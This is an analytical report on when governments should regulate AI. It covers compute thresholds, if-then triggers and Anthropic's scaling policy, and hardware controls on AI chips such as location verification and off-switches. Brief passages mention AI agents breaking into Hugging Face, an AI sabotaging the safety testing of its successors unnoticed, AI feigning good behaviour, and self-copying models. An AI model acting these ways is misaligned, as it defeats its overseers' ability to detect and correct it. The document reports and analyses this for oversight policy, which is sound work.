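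The old threshold is therefore too low if the rule is meant for the most advanced models of the day, and it should rise as those models advance. If the rule is meant for every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold is too high and should fall by about two-thirds a year. The AI Act does not settle which purpose the rule serves. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it, and must consider algorithmic improvements, which suggests lowering it.

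### Revised, copied or left alone

The Commission has not used that power. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the following month. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one. That summer the EU amended the Act, mainly to give organisations more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The rules for general-purpose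 models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25.

The US order is no longer in force, but lawmakers still use its 10^26 threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the thresholds in later American bills to the order, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same number in recent state laws and in the draft Great American AI Act. Several newer proposals add a company-size test, and one drops fixed thresholds.

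| Rule or proposal | Training threshold | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can also designate models by capability | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | None for general models | Revoked |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Developer's revenue | Draft, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Proposal, June 2026 |
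| Secure AI Act | None | What the model can do | Bill, 2026 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the Anthropic framework, whose second test would spare most of the small firms Sacks worries about. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced.

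This record supports the claim that early rules become outdated quickly and that governments are slow to fix them. It is weaker evidence that such rules gain defenders. Bertuzzi describes pressure to change the European number, and the Commission may be reluctant more because a predictable rule is valuable than because any group has a stake in the old one. In the United States, legislators seem to have copied a familiar figure.

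The ageing of the thresholds may also have done less damage than it appears from the numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute thresholds mainly as a first filter to find models that need closer evaluation, and the European rule works partly in that way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Arguing for an exemption means some paperwork for developers, but designation depends on officials noticing a model that the filter missed, so an outdated threshold could do real harm there.

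Waiting would not have solved the problem either. A legislature that started in 2026 would know about reasoning models but would still have to guess what comes after them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests covering all models above 10^26, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from heavy computation at run time. That might suit today's models better, but it could become outdated in the same way.

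### Can a government repair a bad rule later?

Supporters of early action reply that a legislature can amend a flawed rule, but nobody can recover an option once it is lost. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, similarly wants Congress to fix the Great American AI Act, calling it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but harmful overall as written, because it would override so many state laws. This objection also shows that an early rule can itself remove options, in this case those of the states. As a partial remedy, the draft's transparency and auditing duties, and its freeze on the broadest state powers, would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. This makes it harder for a bad rule to survive through neglect, though a good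 one could lapse the same way.

The reply works only where waiting would forfeit the option to act. A legislature can pass a compute threshold in any year, but any such threshold becomes less useful as training gets cheaper and more of a model's ability comes from elsewhere. Leicht and Barnett draw opposite conclusions from much the same trend. Leicht concludes that the target of regulation has changed and may change again, while Barnett concludes that governments are losing a means of control. Leicht's conclusion is more persuasive for the details of a rule, such as the number at which a threshold is set. Barnett's is more persuasive for the physical ability to find large clusters of chips, which governments would need under many different rules.

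### Resilience has a lead time too

Defences do not expire as chip controls can, but they are of little use if the attack comes first. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and that protecting them will take investment and planning. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models provides for access up to 30 days before release. If a hospital system needs two years to replace vulnerable software, neither 30 days nor a few months is enough warning, so it has to start before anyone has built the model that makes the work urgent.

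Progress has been slow. In November 2026, 19 months after *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected component of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame the US government's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier, which helps explain the appeal of restrictions. A realistic comparison therefore has to weigh imperfect restrictions against the defences governments are likely to build rather than the ones they ought to build.

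Resilience also assumes that society survives the first disaster and can learn from it. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It still cautiously favours such measures for now, while governments become better prepared to change course. But governments cannot recall published weights, so this policy also forfeits an option to act later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that gradual effects do not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies, but says some of the same policies may be right because defenders must keep pace with attackers.

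### What supporters of waiting would do now

Leicht opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws because urgent action might become necessary at any time. He wants governments to work now on transparency, their own technical capacity, geopolitics and resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, but one that can't keep dangerous abilities scarce for long. These positions overlap with Barnett's preparations, especially on reporting and whistleblowers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about measures that would give governments direct control over chips or models.

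Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that their view could stop applying. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. If a discontinuity came, their advice to be ready to change course would presumably allow stronger controls. But a government could impose those controls quickly only if it had already built the means, such as a way to track chips.

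Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. If they are right, a government that delays both restrictions and defences may lose the chance to rely on resilience, the milder option.

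## The case for setting triggers in advance

Narayanan and Barnett disagree about restricting AI now, but both accept that future events could justify stronger controls. Neither has specified exactly which events would do so, or what governments would then do. A middle view is that governments and companies should leave AI largely unrestricted for now, but choose in advance a trigger, which is an observable event, and the action it would set off.

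### From company promises to law

AI companies adopted triggers before governments did. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. A year later, Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) described the general form, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky wanted to prepare for dangers that models did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

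Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since begun to require leading developers to publish such frameworks. A duty to publish is weaker than a trigger set in law, because the company still chooses the threshold and the response. The AI Act's compute threshold is closer to such a trigger, but compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

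### What a trigger is worth

In the worked example, a government that installed its mechanism at once had an expected cost of 1.4. Suppose it instead installs only when it sees a warning sign. If the danger is real, the sign appears in time nine times out of ten. If there is no danger, the sign still appears a quarter of the time, and the government pays 1 for nothing. The expected cost is

0.2 × [0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20] + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.14.

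That is better than installing at once, even though the sign is fairly unreliable. A false alarm costs 1, while missing a real danger costs an extra 17, so the government should prefer an early trigger that sometimes gives false alarms to a late one that never does. But with the same rate of false alarms, installing at once is better if the sign appears in time in fewer than about 82 percent of the dangerous cases.

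### Warning time and lead time

Whether a sign appears in time depends on how the warning compares with the lead time of the response. The comparison has four steps:

1. Estimate how long it will take AI to get from the trigger to the dangerous level of ability.
2. Subtract the time needed to notice and confirm that the trigger event has happened.
3. Subtract the time needed to decide.
4. Check that what remains is longer than the lead time.

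How long a safety buffer lasts depends on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's original policy aimed for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustrative baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a doubled pace in which it grows 81-fold. A sixfold buffer would last nearly ten months at the baseline pace and about five at the doubled pace.

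Testing takes up some of that time. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model can pass the warning level just after one test and be at four times that level by the next. That leaves a factor of 1.5, or about two months at the baseline pace and one month at the doubled pace. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

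Some responses take months to complete. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as October 6, seven and a half months later and ahead of schedule. If Anthropic had waited for a trigger before starting, it would have needed about seven and a half months' warning to finish in time.

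Other responses take years. SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND, is meant to protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The chip-tracking rule in the Chip Security Act could also take years. A capability trigger is unlikely to give that much warning, so a government that may want such a response has to start preparing it now and use the trigger only to decide whether to put the response into effect.

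Slowing AI down would lengthen the warning without changing the lead time. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had already argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He later proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (reported by Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Even 90 days is less than half the time the company needed for its new testing method.

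### Nobody can agree that the event has happened

Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

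The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic defined it as the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. By July the company had reworded it. One way to meet the new version is if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

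In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company conceded in a fuller, private version of the report that the speedup could plausibly be greater than that. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A day later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence.

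On November 10 Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In the document it had published with its newest model a day earlier, the company said it believed that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the document concerns a single model. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to declare it. At the doubled pace, that delay would have used up most of a five-month warning.

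Outsiders could not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question either.

### The event comes after the damage

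A government could avoid this kind of argument by choosing a trigger that nobody could dispute, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI, but it would then be acting after the harm had happened. A test on a finished model can also come too late. If Barnett is right that creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, the trigger has to come before the training run that produces it.

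Some harms might produce no visible event. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers the danger of an AI system sabotaging the training or safety testing of its successors. Such sabotage would usually have to go unnoticed to be irreversible, so a government that waited for a reported incident might never act.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is one way to get an earlier warning. In November it allowed the company to declare the threshold met before any single model had clearly met it. But expectations are easier to dispute than measurements, and a company with a reason to delay can lower its expectations. Training compute partly avoids this trade-off because developers can predict it, but its link to danger is weaker.

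### The party that promised drops the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that omits the unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It had considered defining those requirements so that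 it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's new policy still provides for delay in two situations. The company will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It does not promise to delay in a close race with careless rivals, which is the case that worries many people most.

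Critics returned to the decision on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a statement accusing the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited the dropped commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The signatories also included a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so they probably do not all want the same remedy.

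Anthropic's argument has some force. Karnofsky's 2024 primer warned that if-then commitments might be too hard to enforce universally. A company can pause alone for only about as long as its lead lasts, and Amodei says the gaps between American developers are rarely more than a few months. But Anthropic gave up its promise before anything had tested it. The company conceded that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

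Anthropic has since shown that it can withstand at least a short delay. On November 30 it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and its share price rose 15.9 percent that day. The decision was voluntary rather than a response to a trigger, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it.

A company may also have good reasons to change a trigger. Anthropic once planned to require stricter safeguards when a model reached a certain ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it changed the plan so that reaching this level would prompt further testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had assumed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, leaves less room for such revisions. It imagines the triggers that people would have written in 2020, such as an AI feigning good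 behaviour, argues that models have now met or nearly met them, and concludes that developers should pause. But people in 2020 might have chosen bad triggers. When a company changes a trigger, it helps to ask why. Anthropic had revised its view of the danger in October 2024, while in February 2026 it mostly cited the difficulty and cost of complying alone.

A trigger loses much of its value if the promise to act on it is unreliable. In the example above, the expected cost returns to 4 if the government ignores the sign when it appears, so the trigger is better than installing at once only if the government is at least 91 percent likely to keep its word. A law binding every developer would deal with the competitive problem. Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. American AI legislation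 has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### Protection against acting too soon

People who favour waiting have their own reasons to want triggers. If a government commits to leaving developers alone until a particular event happens, officials will find it harder to impose controls in response to a passing scare. A trigger can also include a condition for ending the controls, which would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that emergency powers spread.

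Someone who rejects every observation proposed as a trigger, or who would want restrictions whatever the evidence showed, is probably not waiting for evidence. But people can have honest reasons for refusing to name a trigger. Leicht looked for a reliable signal and found none, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can yet specify the right tests in detail. Someone in that position could still name one event that would clearly be enough, or set a date to revisit the question.

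### What to write down

A usable trigger needs at least the following:

- **The observation and the observer.** Someone other than the party under the obligation should make the measurement, with access to confidential evidence and the right to publish a verdict.
- **What happens if the result is unclear.** When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It found the cost reasonable for the level it had reached by 2025, but a pause would cost more.
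- **The action and its lead time.** Any part that takes longer than the expected warning has to begin before the trigger.
- **A deadline for confirming and deciding.** Without one, a dispute like that of autumn 2026 can use up the warning.
- **Who is bound and who can change the terms.** Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, with its own board approving changes. A law would at least take that power away from the company.
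- **When the action ends.** This could be a safety standard that the developer must meet, or a date after which the restriction lapses unless the government renews it.

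## What can be built into AI chips and what can be added later

A trigger is useful only if the action it sets off is still possible when the trigger is met. For AI chips, that often depends on whether engineers can retrofit a feature, meaning add it after the chip is sold. If they can, a government loses little by postponing the decision, but otherwise every chip that ships without the feature will always lack it. The claim that governments must act on chips "now or never" is therefore true only for features that can't be retrofitted.

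Engineers can put a feature in one of three places. Software on the server is the easiest to add, but the owner can remove it. Firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, is harder to tamper with because the chip can reject any version its maker has not signed. Circuits in the silicon are the hardest to defeat, but nobody can add them after the chip is made. Adding software or firmware later also usually requires the owner's cooperation. A smuggler will not install an update that reports where a chip is, so it may be too late to add one to smuggled chips, even though the update is simple.

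In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working prototypes or products, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no new research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The last column of the table gives Ansari's ratings for the main proposals.

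| Mechanism | What it does | Can chips already sold have it? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is within some distance of a known server | Yes, through software or firmware | Near-term; a strongly tamper-resistant version requires R&D |
| Renewable licences | Slow or stop a chip unless an authority keeps renewing its permission | Perhaps, through firmware, with weaker security | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to withstand states |
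| Compute metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Partly, by adapting existing counters | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Proves what a chip was running | Partly, on recent chips | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Put a guard processor between the chip and the outside world | No, except perhaps by sealing whole servers | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Spread thousands of licence checks across the chip | No | Requires R&D |

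### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and notes the time taken, t. Since the signal had to go out and return, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t / 2,

where v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for at most 150 km of distance, or 100 km if the signal went entirely by fibre.

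Suppose a customer in Singapore buys a chip, and the chip answers a landmark there in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that officials can use a quick reply to rule out greater distances. They would have to repeat the test or send an inspector after a slow reply, because it proves little. GPS would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

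The main way to cheat is to extract a chip's key and put it in another device near the landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying the chip by its physical characteristics instead.

Location checks are the best candidate for a retrofit. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million, and Ansari adds that this sum would cover several dozen landmarks over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau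 of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is a partial test. Owners install a program on their servers that reports each chip's condition to Nvidia. It runs on three generations of chips, but Nvidia supports signed reports only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 also has a built-in key and can sign reports, so the lack of support may reflect Nvidia's choices more than a hardware limit. The service was optional at first, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The service already covers more than 100,000 deployed chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location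 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date or say which models the requirement covers.

### How much location checks would help

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of whether such checks are worth having. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network connections or timed replies, and judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in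 any of them, though inspectors would still be needed to follow up suspicious results.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is less encouraging than the IAPS estimate. It also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so the checks would miss a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia. They would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

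The researchers recommend that BIS first let companies choose their own methods, then consider a mandate after a testing period. They want one body to keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Starting this way gives up little flexibility, since BIS could still change the method after seeing how it works.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 reaching China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred undetected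 smuggling. New location checks will mostly miss these chips, because their owners have a strong incentive to block their responses. Each month without checks may therefore add to a stock of chips that governments can't retrofit, even though the checks need no new chip hardware.

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking every advanced chip is not yet viable and could do more harm than good. Nvidia's service now makes the claim about viability harder to defend. The claim about harm is stronger, because buyers may distrust chips that report on them. In August 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quoted a report that China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips, citing unnamed US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Suspicion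 alone could send some buyers to other suppliers. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which export controls that are too strict speed up a rival's own chip development. If buyers did switch, the government would lose its influence over them as well as the tracking mechanism.

### Licences that a chip must renew

A renewable licence can stop a chip from working, whereas a location check only reports where the chip is. The chip keeps a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and the owner passes it to an authority. The authority returns a licence signed with its private key and valid only for that number. The chip checks the signature and tops up its allowance. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops. In one RAND design that Ansari describes, it drops to 1 percent of its normal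 performance. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features in a similar way.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) argues that existing chips could support licensing through a firmware update within a year if they have three fairly common security features. The chip has to reject firmware that its maker has not signed, or the owner could write a version that skips the licence check. It also has to reject older firmware, or the owner could reinstall a version from before licensing began. Finally, it needs secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100's protection against older versions may be too weak and that new chips might be needed. Firmware licences might therefore restrain an ordinary company but not a determined state.

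The authority's private key is a new security risk. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. A government could also withhold licences from a country during an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative for this reason, apart from any engineering problems. One proposal would require several governments to approve licences. If all of them had to agree, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing, so majority approval would be safer for customers.

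The Chip Security Act is more modest. A sentence quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring kill switches. That protects chipmakers from having to install one. The paper says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the quoted sentence would not by itself stop chipmakers from installing one or prevent a later law from requiring it.

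### Measuring and proving what a chip has done

Compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them. Metering would provide one. The H100 already counts its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips, and engineers could adapt these counters. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A determined owner might therefore falsify the results, so a trustworthy meter probably needs new circuits.

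Attestation lets an outsider verify facts about a chip. In Nvidia's service, the chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key installed at the factory. Nvidia then compares the measurements with the values it expects, daily or on request. This can show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not what the chip has been computing.

To prove that, the chip would have to run the work in an isolated area that even its owner can't alter. It could then certify, for instance, that a developer had run a particular safety test or had not used a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model. On the H100 this works for only one chip at a time, but training a frontier model takes thousands. Nvidia has indicated that later products will support more chips at once.

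Another approach is to check samples of a training run. The developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and firmware records a digital fingerprint of each one so that nobody can falsify the record later. An inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots and repeats the training between them on a cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, that part of the record is probably true. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

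Inspectors can also measure chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps that record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors that measure how much power the chips use. If a hidden job is running, the declared job will seem too slow or the chips will draw more power than the declared job needs. This equipment goes into the data centre rather than the chip, so it works with older chips, provided the owner lets inspectors in.

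### A guard processor around the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine most of these functions. A separate guard processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations, record fingerprints of training data, enforce a licence and prove that certain work did not take place. It could also time its own signals to a landmark and report that it was in a permitted area without disclosing where. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets or blow tiny fuses to disable the chip.

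"Flexible" means that governments could change the rules after installing the hardware. They could therefore install it before agreeing on what to restrict, but a later government could also load harsher rules onto the same machines.

An update cannot add a guard processor to an old chip, but sealing an entire server in a tamper-proof case might work for existing chips if their owners handed them over. The guard would also slow the chip by an unknown amount, because all the chip's traffic has to pass through it. The design's proponents are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

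### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more secure form of licensing, in which each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks" rather than one check that an attacker might bypass. Each block controls a piece of essential logic, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data. The block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. At zero the block stops, and calculations that depend on it go wrong. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

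The blocks check signatures using a public key fixed in their circuits, so the chip holds no secret to steal. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5 percent to the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari suspects that the increase would be larger once designers add defences against attackers who manipulate the voltage or read secrets from power use.

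No update can add these blocks to a finished chip, so off-switches are the clearest example of an option that is lost with each chip sold. They are also among the riskiest mechanisms to install early, because a design flaw could stop legitimate customers' chips and the maker could not remove the faulty circuits.

### Evidence of tampering instead of tamper-proof chips

An owner with enough time and money can probably defeat any of these mechanisms on a single chip. Ansari argues that the mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminal groups. Against states, they should ensure that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to do with nuclear material. A state laboratory could edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be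 impractical. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect an entire production run.

Sampling makes this standard practical. If a country had altered 5 percent of its declared chips, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they could recognise it. That holds whether the country has 10,000 chips or a million. If it had altered only 1 percent, they would need to open about 300 for the same chance.

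The argument works better for a treaty whose members accept inspections than for export controls, because nobody will inspect a smuggled chip in a country that keeps inspectors out. A mechanism on such a chip would have to resist attack without the help of inspections, which favours built-in circuits over firmware.

### The Clipper chip

The US government has already tried once to build a mechanism into hardware before it was too late. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. During a call, the chip also sent a block of data containing the key for that call. Investigators could unlock the block with both halves of the chip's key,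 once they had legal authority to obtain them.

Officials feared that the spread of strong encryption would end their ability to wiretap. They made the Escrowed Encryption Standard voluntary and hoped that government purchases would establish it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* how users could keep the encryption but block investigators' access. The receiving chip checked the data that provided this access with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average. The call would then go through, but investigators couldn't use the block.

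Few people outside government wanted the device. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government, and criminals could use free encryption software instead. By 1996 the project had effectively ended. Officials had been right that their chance to secure access was disappearing, since encryption did spread without it. But losing that chance was better than taking it, because Clipper would have put a weakness in every user's telephone while missing many of the people it was meant to catch.

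Location verification differs from Clipper in most of these respects. It reads none of the customer's data, and no agency needs to hold a key to that data. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program, and the FlexHEG designers recommend open security components, so outsiders can look for flaws like the one Blaze found. The customers are mainly data centres, which already deal with export rules. They also have fewer alternatives than Clipper's did, because anyone can copy encryption software but only a few companies can make leading AI chips.

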